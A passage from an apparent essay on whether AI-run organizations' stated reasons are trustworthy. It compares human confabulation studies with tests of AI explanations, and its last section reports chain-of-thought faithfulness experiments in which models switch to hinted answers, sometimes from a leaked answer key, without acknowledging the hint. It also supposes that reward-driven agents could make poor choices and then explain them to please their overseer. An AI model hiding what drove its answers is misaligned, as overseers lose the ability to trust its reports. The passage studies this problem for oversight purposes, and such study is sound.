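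The researchers varied the precedent and the defendant separately. Half of the judges received an earlier decision by the same tribunal that supported the conviction, and the others received one that supported overturning it. The defendant was either a Croat who deeply regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, or a Serb who showed no remorse and publicly ridiculed the tribunal. His attitude after the war was legally irrelevant.

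The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, but they upheld the unsympathetic defendant's conviction 45 percentage points more often than the sympathetic defendant's. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more. The judges' written reasons never mentioned the defendants' characteristics and focused on the precedent and other legal and policy considerations.

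In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making*, Spamann and Klöhn (2024) gave the same case to 91 law students and got the opposite result. The students followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, then gave it to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, 25 times in each of the four versions. The comparisons they publish imply roughly these rates of upholding the conviction:

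| Defendant and precedent | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic, precedent supports conviction | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Unsympathetic, precedent supports conviction | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Sympathetic, precedent supports reversal | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Unsympathetic, precedent supports reversal | 88% | 61% | 72% |

The judges were, if anything, more likely to uphold the conviction when the precedent went against it. This is probably chance, because each percentage for the judges is based on only about six to ten people.

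Posner and Saran also counted what each group mentioned in its reasons:

| Mentioned in the written reasons | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent | 61% | 63% | 99% |
| Statute | 34% | 46% | 76% |
| Policy | 16% | 63% | 0% |
| Sympathy for the defendant | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The judges did not mention the factor that apparently influenced their decisions, and most of them cited precedent, which apparently did not. The students cited precedent about as often, but their decisions did depend on it. By this measure the students gave truer reasons than the judges, although the two groups said similar things about precedent.

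The judges may not have been confabulating. Some may have known that they felt sorry for the defendant and left that out, which would make their reasons a pretext. Others may have treated the task as Swati would have, and defended the judgment in the terms lawyers expect of a judicial opinion. As in the stockings study, nobody can tell which individuals the factor influenced. A judge who upheld the remorseful defendant's conviction and cited the precedent may have described their reasons accurately.

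The size of the effect is uncertain too. In the data Posner and Saran use, 9 of the 16 judges who saw the sympathetic defendant upheld his conviction, compared with 14 of the 15 who saw the other defendant, a gap of 37 percentage points. Three judges voted to reverse but wrote reasons that suggested they meant to uphold. If these figures still count those three votes as reversals, counting them as votes to uphold would narrow the gap to either 18 or 31 points, depending on which defendant each judge saw. Posner and Saran also note that a judge could arguably see remorse as evidence of what the defendant had intended at the time, in which case sympathy would not be the only explanation.

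Later studies support the finding about precedent better than the one about sympathy. *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann et al., 2021) tested 299 judges from seven countries and could barely detect any effect of precedent, which it estimated to be smaller than the effect of the defendant's irrelevant attributes. *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making* (Holste and Spamann, 2023) reviewed the few experiments that directly vary the law and called its effect "puzzlingly weak." But *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2022) gave 61 federal judges a more ordinary case about a car accident and found no evidence that sympathy mattered.

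The judges in the accident case had to choose which state's law applied. Kansas limited damages for pain and suffering to $250,000, while Nebraska had no limit, and the court had already put the badly injured plaintiff's losses at $750,000. The researchers varied where the accident happened, where the two people lived, and whether the court sat in Wyoming or South Dakota. Wyoming uses the law of the place of the accident, while South Dakota has a looser standard that generally favors the law of the state where both people live.

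Posner and Saran (2026) report in *Silicon Formalism* that the judges chose the legally correct state only 52% of the time. They suggest that many judges did not want to limit the plaintiff's compensation. The law required the limit in 46% of the judges' cases, but only 31% of the judges applied it, a difference of about nine judges. Most of the written opinions did not mention the limit's effect on her compensation. One judge who chose Kansas, which limits compensation, listed where the accident happened, where the plaintiff was treated and where the car was rented, all legitimate considerations under the South Dakota standard.

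This is weaker evidence of an unstated cause than the war crimes case. Klerman and Spamann did not set out to test reluctance to apply the limit, and their design makes that reluctance hard to separate from other preferences, such as a general liking for the law of the place of the accident. Some judges may have misread where the plaintiff lived. Posner and Saran also doubt that the South Dakota standard has only one correct answer, so some of the apparent errors may have been legitimate uses of discretion. They add that a vague standard can give judges "cover" for doing what they think is just. If so, a looser rule would make both a judge's decisions and his reasons harder to check.

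### What the language models wrote

GPT-4o's reasons in the war crimes case look truer than the judges'. It almost always cited the precedent, and it upheld the conviction 98% of the time when the precedent supported doing so and 76% when it did not. It never mentioned sympathy, which had no significant effect on its decisions. But because it cited the precedent so consistently, readers can infer little from the citation about any particular decision. In most runs it would probably have upheld the conviction under either precedent.

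In a further test, Posner and Saran told the model that real judges are influenced by sympathy and that it should take sympathy into account. It often mentioned the defendant's good qualities and then dismissed them as irrelevant. The strong effect of precedent on its decisions disappeared, but the model still referred to precedent in 89% of its explanations. Counting those references would therefore have given a misleading picture of what was driving the decisions.

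The researchers also asked GPT-4o to predict how many of 25 federal judges would uphold the conviction. It predicted 18 in three of the versions and 17 in the fourth, so the defendant's character evidently had little effect on its predictions. This may be partly because it learned about judging from published opinions, in which judges seldom mention when a defendant's remorse changed the result.

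In the accident case, a later model, GPT-5, chose the legally correct state in all 200 runs. Its decisions changed whenever the law required a different answer and never changed with the parties' characters. When it cited the applicable rule as its reason, its decisions fit that reason much better than the judges' decisions fit theirs. But both experiments used artificial cases with a fairly clear legal answer, and Posner and Saran leave open whether a judge who never departs from the formal law is a better one.

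### Excluding jurors and choosing police chiefs

In American trials, lawyers can exclude a limited number of prospective jurors without giving a reason, but they may not exclude anyone because of race. Since *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), a lawyer who appears to have done so must give a race-neutral reason, and the judge must decide whether it is genuine.

Sommers and Norton (2007), in *Race-Based Judgments, Race-Neutral Justifications*, tested this procedure with college students, law students and practicing lawyers. Each played a prosecutor in the trial of a Black defendant and had to exclude one of two prospective jurors. One was a journalist who had written about police misconduct, and the other was an advertising executive who distrusted statistics. A prosecutor could reasonably object to either. The researchers varied which of the two was Black. Participants excluded the journalist 77%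 of the time when he was Black and 53% of the time when he was white.

Very few participants mentioned race as a reason. They usually cited the journalist's interest in police misconduct or the executive's distrust of statistics, depending on whom they had excluded. Each explanation was plausible, and a judge hearing it in a single trial would have had little basis for rejecting it. As with the judges' explanations, some of these were probably true, since more than half of the participants would apparently have excluded the journalist whatever his race.

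Washington State's rule now accounts for this problem. Since 2018, its courts have had to reject an exclusion if an objective observer, defined as someone aware of unconscious bias, could view race as a factor. The judge no longer has to decide whether the lawyer is lying. This test is easier to apply to someone who sincerely gives a false reason, though it may also block some exclusions in which race played no part.

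Hiring decisions leave more room for inventing reasons, because the people choosing can change what counts as a good candidate. Uhlmann and Cohen (2005), in *Constructed Criteria*, asked people to evaluate a man or a woman for the job of police chief. Some applicants had experience on the street but little formal education, and others were well educated but had little street experience. People tended to treat whichever strength the man had as more important for the job, though they did not rate him as more streetwise or better educated than a woman with the same record. Someone who hired him could then point to a real qualification and a sensible criterion, even though his sex had influenced the choice of criterion.

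Such a person would give a partly true answer if asked for the reason. "We needed someone with an education" may describe what they weighed, but the problem is why they gave it so much weight. In another of the studies, the discrimination disappeared when people committed to criteria before learning the applicant's sex.

That result is a good argument for contemporaneous records that set out the criteria before anyone sees the options. A hiring panel that writes down its criteria after reading the applications may already have bent them to fit its favorite. If it writes them beforehand and sticks to them, the favorite's application cannot shape them. The purchasing department could likewise record how much it will weigh price and punctuality before it sees which suppliers do well on each.

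None of these studies observed an institution making a real decision. The judges worked alone for less than an hour, without clerks or colleagues. Most of Sommers and Norton's participants were students, and so were Uhlmann and Cohen's. The studies also don't test the credit notices that Regulation B requires, for which a lender using a scoring system could calculate the true reasons. They support the premise that officials' stated reasons can omit what influenced their decisions, but they don't show how often institutions' reasons are false.

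### What changes when a group decides

Institutions have some advantages over the individuals in these experiments, starting with their records. Questioning Ross alone could not have established that his department had looked for another agency to request the citizenship data, but his staff's dated messages showed it.

When an institution makes the same type of decision many times, people can check its stated reasons against the pattern of decisions. In *Flowers v. Mississippi* (2019), the Supreme Court looked at one prosecutor's record over six trials of the same man. The state had excluded 41 of the 42 Black prospective jurors it could have excluded. The race-neutral reason for any single exclusion might have seemed believable, but the pattern made the explanations much harder to accept. Similarly, if a purchasing department drops hundreds of suppliers a year and cites late deliveries,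 the firm could check whether late deliveries predict which suppliers it drops.

These advantages depend on someone investigating. In the census case, the evidence came out only through lawsuits, and the courts would normally have considered only the record the department chose to submit. Institutions also have stronger incentives to misstate their reasons than a shopper explaining a choice of stockings, and their lawyers know which reasons a court will accept. Under the *Chenery* rule, an agency has good reason to list every ground that might survive review, including some that played little part in the decision.

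A sincere decision-maker can also unknowingly act on someone else's motive. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), a hospital fired a technician who served in the Army Reserve. The executive who fired him relied partly on a disciplinary warning, but there was evidence that his supervisors had given him the warning because they were hostile to his military service. The Supreme Court held that an employer could be liable in such a case. The executive might truthfully say "I fired him because of his disciplinary record" and still leave out the supervisors' hostility, the cause that mattered most legally.

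Adding more decision-makers is often supposed to cancel out individual bias. *Motivations of individual judges and how they act as a group* describes an argument that large international courts limit the danger of judges favoring their own countries, because one judge's vote will rarely be decisive. Suppose one judge always votes for her country, and every other judge independently votes against it with probability 0.8. Her vote decides the case only if the others split evenly. On a court of three, the chance of this is

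2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32.

On a court of 15, it is

3,432 × 0.8⁷ × 0.2⁷ ≈ 0.01,

where 3,432 is the number of ways that 14 judges can split seven to seven. But the same paper warns that judges do not vote independently. They deliberate and form coalitions, so one committed judge may bring the rest of the court along.

Numbers are also no protection against a bias that everyone shares. If each judge upholds a conviction with probability p, and three judges vote independently, the chance that a majority upholds it is

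p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

In the war crimes data, individual judges upheld the conviction about 56% of the time for the sympathetic defendant and 93% for the unsympathetic one. A panel of three such judges would uphold the convictions about 59% and 99% of the time. The gap between the defendants would grow slightly, from 37 to 39 points, and the judges would probably still not mention sympathy in their opinion. Discussion might help if one judge pointed out that remorse was irrelevant, but judges are unlikely to object to an influence none of them has noticed.

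### A panel with no reason of its own

Voting can create another difficulty, even when every member knows and truthfully reports their own reasons. Suppose a panel of three managers at the firm, Ana, Ben and Chloe, reviews the bracket supplier's contract. The firm's rules let them end it if either deliveries were persistently late or the price was well above the market rate.

| | Persistently late? | Price too high? | End the contract? |
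|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ben | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chloe | No | No | No |
| Majority | No | No | Yes |

The panel ends the contract by two votes to one. When the supplier asks why, the panel can't accurately say that it found the deliveries persistently late, because two of the three members thought they weren't. It can't say that it found the price too high either, because two members disagreed with that too. A majority supported the decision but no majority supported any one reason for it, a conflict legal scholars call the doctrinal paradox. A letter that gives a single reason on the panel's behalf will therefore be false, even if its author is honest.

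The decision still had causes. If every delivery had arrived on time, Ana would have voted to keep the supplier, and the contract would have survived by two votes to one. If the price had been lower, Ben would have changed his vote, with the same result. Late deliveries and price were therefore both causes, though a majority rejected each as grounds for ending the contract. A counterfactual test would identify both causes, but it would not show that the panel had endorsed either.

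The voting procedure also affected the outcome. If the chair had asked the panel to vote on lateness and then on price, both grounds would have failed and the supplier would have kept the contract. None of the three managers is likely to mention the procedure when explaining their vote. The position of the clothes on the table had a similar effect in the stockings study, but here an outsider could find the chair's choice of procedure in the minutes.

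The census case had a similar structure. Chief Justice Roberts and four colleagues held that the evidence was enough to support adding the question, and Roberts and the other four justices held that the department's explanation was contrived. Only Roberts joined both parts of the opinion, so no other justice endorsed the full argument that the decision was reasonable but the reason given for it was not genuine. Readers can see this because the Court publishes which justices joined each part.

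The firm's panel could do the same. It could tell the supplier that one member voted to end the contract because of late deliveries, that another did so because of the price, and that neither vote would have been enough alone. This explanation would be faithful and more useful to the supplier than a single invented reason, since fixing either problem would have saved the contract. The panel would have to record each member's vote and reasons before anyone drafts the letter. A team of AI agents that decides by vote would need to keep the same record.

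## Deciding whether AI-run organizations should meet a higher standard than human ones

Judges, lawyers and hiring panels sometimes give reasons that omit the deciding factor, and people still rely on those reasons. Supporters of the parity standard conclude that nobody should ask more of AI systems. Critics have several different replies, and how much each one matters depends on how the director wants to use the answer.

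### The argument for parity

In 2018 a committee of the UK's House of Lords wrote that it was not acceptable to deploy an AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system could give "a full and satisfactory explanation" for its decisions. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and Gavaghan reply that human officials cannot meet such a demand either. Their argument has four main steps:

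1. People who give reasons for a decision do not reveal the mental processes behind it, and they are often mistaken about those processes.
2. Their reasons are still good enough for most purposes, because the people affected mainly need a justification they can understand.
3. AI systems that make or support the same decisions do the same job, so they should offer the same type of explanation.
4. They can offer it.

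The examples given for the first step are judges who settle on a fair outcome and then look for a precedent to support it, and loan officers who favor well-dressed applicants. The experiments on self-knowledge support this step for influences people fail to notice, but much less for considerations they deliberately weigh.

The second step draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways of explaining behavior. An explanation can describe what a thing is physically made of, how its parts work together, or what it believes and wants. Suppose Mary stays home on Saturday night because she overspent last week and is saving for a house. Those reasons explain her decision well, and an account of her neurons would not help a friend who wondered why she stayed in. Zerilli and colleagues want AI decisions to be explained the same way, in terms of beliefs, aims and reasons rather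 than internal machinery.

The paper reprints some explanations of a car insurance quote as examples of what AI systems can offer. One lists the factors that raised or lowered the driver's predicted risk. Another tells the driver that she would have qualified for the cheapest tier if she had done 10% or less of her driving at night.

These examples show that the argument is mostly about how detailed an explanation should be, which is separate from whether it is true. The sentence about night driving is true only if less night driving would have changed the price, so it is a claim about an actual cause. "Late deliveries" and "a rival's lower price" are equally simple answers, and the director can want the true one without asking to see any code. Someone could therefore agree that explanations should be short and in ordinary terms, and still insist that they name the factors that made the difference.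 A supporter of parity who rejects this has to argue that AI systems need not be more accurate about those factors than people are.

Zerilli and colleagues think standards should depend on the stakes, whoever is deciding. For parole decisions they would want regular independent reviews or published reasons, while for ranking web pages, certifying the system once might be enough. As an exception, they think a stricter standard for AI systems would probably be justified if those systems became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people. They made no such exception for explanations because, as far as they knew, nobody had argued that algorithms could be more transparent than people.

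Some indirect evidence supports Zerilli and colleagues' suspicion that critics overestimate how transparent people are. *The effect of subjective understanding on patients' trust in AI* found that patients felt they understood AI less well than humans in a hospital service that prepares intravenous drugs, and suggests that this may be why they trusted AI less. It adds that people's sense of understanding is often an illusion. If so, part of the demand for better explanations from machines may come from false confidence that we understand people.

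But the same illusion can make an AI system's explanation seem better than it is. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes a study by Chromik and colleagues in which people felt they understood an AI system after reading its explanations, yet did poorly at predicting its decisions in new cases. A director who finds the department's reasons satisfying could test their own understanding by guessing which supplier the agents will drop next.

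### Parity with whom?

The standard "as well as human decision-makers do" could refer to an average manager, the best one in the industry, or whoever the agents replaced. Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023) face the same problem in *Two Reasons for Subjecting Medical AI Systems to Lower Standards than Humans* when comparing the accuracy of AI systems and doctors. They choose as their benchmark the best doctor who would reasonably have been available, because the world's leading specialist cannot see every patient and a poor doctor is too easy to match.

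An AI-run organization should also be compared with a human organization rather than with one person. Human departments keep minutes, and colleagues question one another. Zerilli and colleagues accept that groups produce more justifications than individuals, but doubt that the justifications are always good. They cite an experiment in which people were more likely to let someone jump a photocopier queue if the person added "because I have to make copies," which is not a real reason. They also say that if a committee were more transparent than a single machine, the problem would be the comparison, not the machine. That defense doesn't cover a department of many AI agents, which could also keep minutes.

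Mainz and colleagues argue that AI can sometimes be held to a lower standard than people. They say it can be right to use an AI system that is slightly less accurate than a doctor if it is much cheaper or faster, because the savings can pay for other care. A similar trade-off applies to explanations. If testing each stated reason cost $5, testing the reasons for all 10,000 of the department's $20 screw orders would cost $50,000, a quarter of what the screws cost. The director would do better to test a sample of these orders and look more closely at the decisions that end contracts.

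### Machines that people can inspect

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, supply the argument Zerilli and colleagues had not found. The argument starts from the principle that people should make important decisions as transparent as they reasonably can. Engineers can often examine an algorithm's design, but neuroscientists cannot yet say how the brain's wiring produces a particular belief. The principle therefore requires more transparency from algorithms than from people.

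Their example is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. The plane's stability software relied heavily on one sensor to measure the plane's angle. When the sensor malfunctioned, the software pushed the nose down. An explanation in terms of beliefs and decisions would be that the software "believed" the plane was climbing and "decided" to correct this. That explanation is accurate, but an engineer who wants to prevent another crash needs to know that a single faulty sensor could cause one.

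One objection is that investigators also look beyond a human pilot's reasons, for example by asking whether he was exhausted. Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that this type of explanation matters for people too. If a neurological disorder makes someone swear involuntarily, the disorder explains the swearing better than any intention does. But such explanations are often unavailable for people. So their view is closer to a single rule, to look as deeply as is practical, than to a double standard. In practice, that rule means looking deeper into machines than into people.

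They add that people bear more responsibility for algorithms than for one another, because they design algorithms and can change them more easily. In the purchasing department, several parties would share this responsibility. An AI developer trained the model, while the firm wrote the agents' instructions, gave them tools and decided which records to keep. The firm may have no access to the model's internal workings, but it can change the file to show on-time deliveries and rerun the decision. It also designed its human departments, through bonuses and reporting lines, and should expect questions about that design when something goes wrong.

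Günther and Kasirzadeh's second argument concerns systems whose decisions have no explanation in terms of beliefs and reasons. They imagine a neural network that looks for dogs in pictures, using the colors of 1,200 pixels. Somewhere inside, it might compute a quantity such as

x₁⁷ × (1 ÷ x₂³) × x₄ × ∛x₅,

where each x is the color value of one pixel. This quantity could be decisive without matching anything a person would recognize as a reason. It may be true that the network would have found a dog if the second pixel had been blue, but knowing this would not help anyone predict its answer for the next picture. Another program could offer a simpler explanation in ordinary words, but nobody could confirm that it matched what the network had computed. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that for such systems people must fall back on explanations of the design, and so must apply a double standard.

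This conclusion is harder to accept, because a formula about pixels doesn't help anyone contest a decision, even if it is the only true explanation available. One could equally conclude that nobody should use such a network where people need reasons, or that its users should judge it by its results. The argument also applies less directly to the purchasing agents, which write fluent explanations in ordinary language. Their overseer has plenty of reasons to read but needs tests to find out whether they are true.

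### Reasons as commitments

Peters argues in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* that supporters of parity overlook what people do after they give a reason. Suppose a manager says she rejected a job applicant for lack of experience. If she then hires someone with even less experience, her colleagues will probably accuse her of inconsistency. She knows this, so she has a motive to give weight to experience in later decisions, even if it had little to do with the first one. Her stated reason therefore regulates her later choices, and other people can use it to predict them.

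Many AI explanations have no such effect. Peters describes LIME, a tool that slightly changes the inputs to a model, observes how the output changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula helps people interpret the model but doesn't change it. Suppose a system uses prisoners' ethnicity to predict whether they will reoffend, and the explanation tool cites their age because age and ethnicity are correlated. The explanation will stay wrong until a programmer notices. A parole officer who gave the same false explanation might start to rely on age, which would make the explanation truer of later decisions.

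Some of the evidence comes from shifts in people's preferences after choice blindness experiments. In the 2018 study of political attitudes by Strandberg and colleagues, the shifts were especially lasting among people who had given reasons for the opinion they were tricked into accepting. Peters also argues that people seldom accuse one another of acting against their stated reasons, which suggests that people usually act consistently with the reasons they give.

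That last point is weak, because colleagues rarely have the evidence to make the accusation. In the jury selection experiment, each lawyer's explanation was plausible, and the effect of race showed up only when researchers compared many decisions. Peters acknowledges that weakness of will can stop people from keeping to their reasons. He also knows of no study that directly compares how well human and AI explanations predict later decisions.

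Even if people do keep to the reasons they give, the benefit is limited. The supplier who lost a contract gains nothing if the manager's reason becomes true next year. The parole officer who starts to rely on age may still rely on ethnicity too. The false reason can then be harder to expose, because the officer's later decisions partly fit it.

Peters also argues that it matters where hidden influences come from. A doctor may no longer be able to say why she is sure of a diagnosis, but her intuition may have grown out of rules she once learned consciously and her profession had tested. A network that finds its own correlations has no such history. Peters accepts that people also absorb prejudices this way, so the argument favors only some human intuitions.

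An AI system's explanations could come to regulate its later decisions. Peters compares a single human with a single opaque model and a separate explanation tool, and says only that such tools currently have no influence on the models they explain. The purchasing agents could store "we drop suppliers that deliver more than 10% of orders late" in their shared notes and read it before the next decision. The firm could then count how often they broke the rule. Until then, it should not assume that the agents will behave as a person would after giving that reason. Peters warns that people may trust AI explanations because they are used to speakers who feel bound by what they have said.

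### Unfamiliar motives

Hill objects to holding people and AI systems to the same standard, even if both explain themselves equally well. What people leave unsaid comes from mental processes that evolved slowly and are much the same in everyone, whereas AI systems differ from one another and change quickly. Hill gives the example of an AI that carries out its instructions by turning the universe into paper clips, which no human would choose to do. Hill also argues that human racism takes fairly predictable forms, but an AI system might find new ways to discriminate and new ways to hide it. A plausible explanation would then make the problem worse by concealing it.

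Hill denies that this is prejudice against machines. If new kinds of humans varied as much as AI systems, changed as fast and might care as little about other people, nobody should entrust decisions to them either.

The argument depends only on overseers knowing roughly which hidden motives to expect from people. Those motives can be bad, and people have started wars and run frauds for reasons they concealed. Unfamiliar processes also don't always lead to worse decisions. In the war crimes experiment, GPT-4o ignored the defendant's remorse, which was legally irrelevant but apparently influenced the judges.

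Hill's point about speed is particularly relevant when a firm replaces the model behind its purchasing agents, because their hidden tendencies may change overnight while their explanations sound the same. The old model's good record would then be weaker evidence about the new model than a manager's record is about her work next year.

If the worry is about hidden processes, more stated reasons of the same quality will not help. An overseer needs evidence of what actually causes the agents' choices, independent of what the agents say, including evidence from unusual situations in which strange motives might show. Hill's argument therefore supports more testing and inspection, but not a rule that merely requires longer explanations.

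### Accepting a justification instead

Some philosophers would avoid much of this dispute by asking organizations to justify their decisions instead of explaining what happened inside the algorithm. A defender of this view can argue that the actual cause of a decision is often uninformative. Suppose the agents dropped the bracket supplier because of its postcode, having learned that suppliers in that area tend to deliver late. "Its postcode" would be the true answer, but the director would need the delivery log to judge whether the decision was right.

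This works well when a person makes the final decision. If the agents recommend dropping the supplier and the director reads their argument, checks the log and agrees, lateness becomes an actual cause of the director's decision, whatever led the agents to recommend it. In an AI-run organization, nobody checks most decisions this way, so the justification may affect only how people feel about the outcome.

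Agents can also give a sound justification for each decision while the overall pattern is unfair. If they drop one supplier because 8% of its orders were late but keep another with 12%, an auditor who compares the two files will notice. The unfairness is harder to spot if they cite lateness for one supplier, price for a second and poor packaging for a third, when all three send invoices that the agents' software has trouble reading. Each complaint could be accurate. To look for the cause, the auditor would have to compare the dropped suppliers with those the agents kept, or rerun the decisions with cleaner invoices.

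People who use AI explanations seem to want both kinds of answer. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) studied explanations from a system that identifies fake reviews. People wanted to know both why the system had called a review fake and why the review was fake. The first question is about the system and the second is about the review itself, so a good answer to one can leave the other unanswered.

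### Scale, shared errors and privacy

One common argument for a higher standard is that a single algorithm can affect millions of people. Zerilli and colleagues reply that a supreme court or a head of government can too, and that anyone making high-stakes decisions should be more transparent. This seems right, but AI systems may still often face a higher standard under such a rule. If one model ran the purchasing departments of a thousand firms, a rule based on stakes would require more transparency from it than from any one firm's manager.

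Copies of a model also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose 100 human managers each have an independent 5% chance of missing a certain type of invoice fraud. On average, five will miss it, and the chance that all of them do is practically zero. Now suppose 100 departments use the same model, and there is a 5% chance that it cannot detect this fraud at all. The average number of failures is still five, but there is a 5% chance that all 100 departments miss the fraud.

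Second opinions suffer in the same way. If a second manager independently checks the first one's work, both miss the fraud with probability

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025,

or 0.25%. If the second reviewer is a copy of the first, the figure may remain 5%. A director should therefore not treat agreement between copies as confirmation of a stated reason. On the other hand, a test that exposes the flaw in one copy exposes it in all of them, and one repair may fix them all. Shared errors are thus a better argument for testing a model thoroughly before many firms use it than for demanding a fuller explanation of each decision. People can share errors too, as the judges in the war crimes experiment apparently did.

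Another argument for a higher standard is that nobody can fire, fine or shame an algorithm. Zerilli and colleagues answer that people need such penalties only because they face temptations that machines lack. This is more convincing for the scoring tools they had in mind than for agents that learn from rewards. AI purchasing agents rewarded for quarterly savings, for example, might learn to buy cheap brackets that break the following year, and then explain the choice in whatever terms the director liked.

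Privacy limits what an employer may do to check a person's reasons. Günther and Kasirzadeh mention in passing that people have a right to privacy that machines do not. A firm that read a manager's private diary to check her explanation would wrong her, even if the diary contained the answer. Reading an AI agent's notes normally wrongs nobody, though the firm would have to protect any personal data about customers or staff in them. The low standard for people therefore partly reflects respect for them, and does not show that the missing information would be useless.

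### What the reason is for

Many of these disagreements shrink once it is clear what someone wants the reason for. A supplier that wants to appeal needs to know the grounds for the decision and see the evidence. If the contract allows the firm to drop suppliers for late deliveries, the supplier can check the delivery log and dispute it, whether a person or an AI agent made the decision. If the supplier suspects a forbidden ground, such as its owner's nationality, it needs to know the actual cause, but it would need that from a human department too. Appeals therefore support demanding the same reasons from AI-run and human organizations.

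The same is true of planning. In *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, Vaassen (2022) imagines an algorithm called GOV-1 that selects people for all government jobs. Even if GOV-1 were the most reliable method available, applicants who did not know what it looked for could not prepare and would lose some control over their lives. They need to know which changes to their applications would change the result, just as the bracket supplier needs to know whether to hire more drivers or cut its price. Vaassen points out that a secretive human committee would do the same harm, so the argument does not require a higher standard for AI. It supports asking both humans and machines for true reasons, and so does not support the parity standard if that standard lets machines be as uninformative as the worst human committees.

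People may also want to know that someone took their case seriously. In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue that decision-makers have duties of consideration toward the people they judge, both in what they find out and in how they act on it. They think automated systems sometimes violate these duties, and that this is a strong objection to opaque ones. A human panel that never opened an application would also violate these duties. The duties are the same in both cases, although it may be harder to tell whether an opaque system has met them.

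Trust depends more on a system's record than on its explanations. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, argues that people can take appropriate responsibility for AI systems used in science without knowing everything about how they work. Explanations are most useful when a system disagrees with someone who has good reason to trust their own judgment. Doctors interviewed for *Physicians' Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* wanted to understand an AI system's reasoning when it differed from their own assessment. It would be just as sensible to want this from a human colleague, so trust is a weak reason for a higher standard when the AI system has a good record on similar decisions, which a new model does not have.

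Learning from mistakes is different because the firm needs to find the cause and fix it. When a human manager cannot say why she dropped a good supplier, the firm may have to settle for retraining her. With AI agents, it can often find the cause through counterfactual tests. The firm should therefore demand a fuller explanation of an AI agent's mistake than of a human's, at least when the error is serious enough to justify the work.

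The case for a higher standard is clearest when overseers use an organization's reasons to notice whether it is drifting from what they want. Suppose, using invented figures, that a firm's human managers and its AI agents each give false reasons for 20 of every 100 decisions. The firm's auditors know what usually lies behind a manager's false reason, such as a bribe, a friendship or a bonus target, and by looking for these they find the real cause in 15 of the 20 cases. They know less about what to look for in the agents, and find the real cause in only five. The auditors are then left with five unexplained decisions by the managers and 15 by the agents, even though both groups gave false reasons equally often.

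Drift can also occur without any single bad decision. Suppose the agents slightly favor suppliers whose catalogs are easy for software to read. Each time they switch suppliers, they can cite a good reason, such as price or punctuality. After two years the firm depends on three large suppliers, which the director never intended. *If transparency is the solution, are we really addressing the problems* warns that focusing on errors in individual decisions can miss harm to collective interests. A director who reads one explanation at a time could likewise miss this change.

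Human departments also drift, by staying loyal to old suppliers or protecting their budgets, but directors have seen this before and know the signs. Many of the influences that people fail to report, such as the position of stockings on a table, seem unlikely to push an organization steadily toward a goal its directors didn't choose. Human confabulation is therefore a poor reason to accept unverified explanations from AI agents when the purpose is to detect drift. The case for holding AI agents to a higher standard would weaken if years of testing showed that their hidden tendencies were stable and harmless, but the testing would have to start again with each substantially new model.

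## Testing the explanations AI systems give of their own decisions

Researchers test AI systems' explanations much as psychologists test people's. They introduce an influence on a model's answer and check whether the model mentions it, or they give a model preferences and ask it to describe them. They can also trace some of the computation inside a model and rerun a decision as often as they like. So far, models can often report how they weigh an option's attributes, but their explanations leave out many influences that changed their answers.

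### Planting a hint

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and it looks like a record of the decision as it was made. To check whether the record is complete, researchers ask a model the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, so the chain of thought should mention it.

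Chen and colleagues ran this test in 2025 with six types of hint. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they found that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Young then tried similar hints with 498 questions on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The five hints that were written statements changed the answer 10,276 times, and the models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in 70% of those cases. The rate ranged from 40% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

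| What the hint claimed | Answers it changed | Share acknowledged in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 36% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 54% |
| The question's data tags list this as the answer | 1,531 | 70% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 78% |
| Someone got this answer by unauthorized access to the key | 3,232 | 79% |

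The first hint resembles a choice blindness experiment because it attributes to the model a choice it never made. The hint changed the model's answer in 11% of runs, compared with 54% for the stolen answer key, but when it did, the model usually didn't mention it in its reasoning.

This design improves on the human version by letting Young identify individual cases of influence, by comparing answers to the same question with and without a hint. Nobody could tell which of Nisbett and Wilson's students the word pairs had influenced. A few of the answers may still have changed by chance, since Young ran each question without a hint only once.

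The percentages are rough. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 75%, almost double Chen's, and Young suggests this is because the new hints were more blatant, the model may have changed, and the criteria for an acknowledgment were broader. Classifying the same 10,276 responses a second way gave an overall rate of 83% instead of 70%. These rates also shouldn't be compared with those of Nisbett and Wilson's students, who explained their answers afterwards and had seen nothing as obvious as a stolen answer key.

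Young also found a large gap between the reasoning and the final answer that a user would normally read. A keyword search found signs of the hint in about 88% of the reasoning texts but only 29% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models systematically suppress the acknowledgment. Part of the gap may instead arise because the instructions told the models to select exactly one answer, which gave them little occasion to explain it. Either way, a director who reads only the agents' final message could miss an influence that was visible in their reasoning.

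### What a mention does not prove

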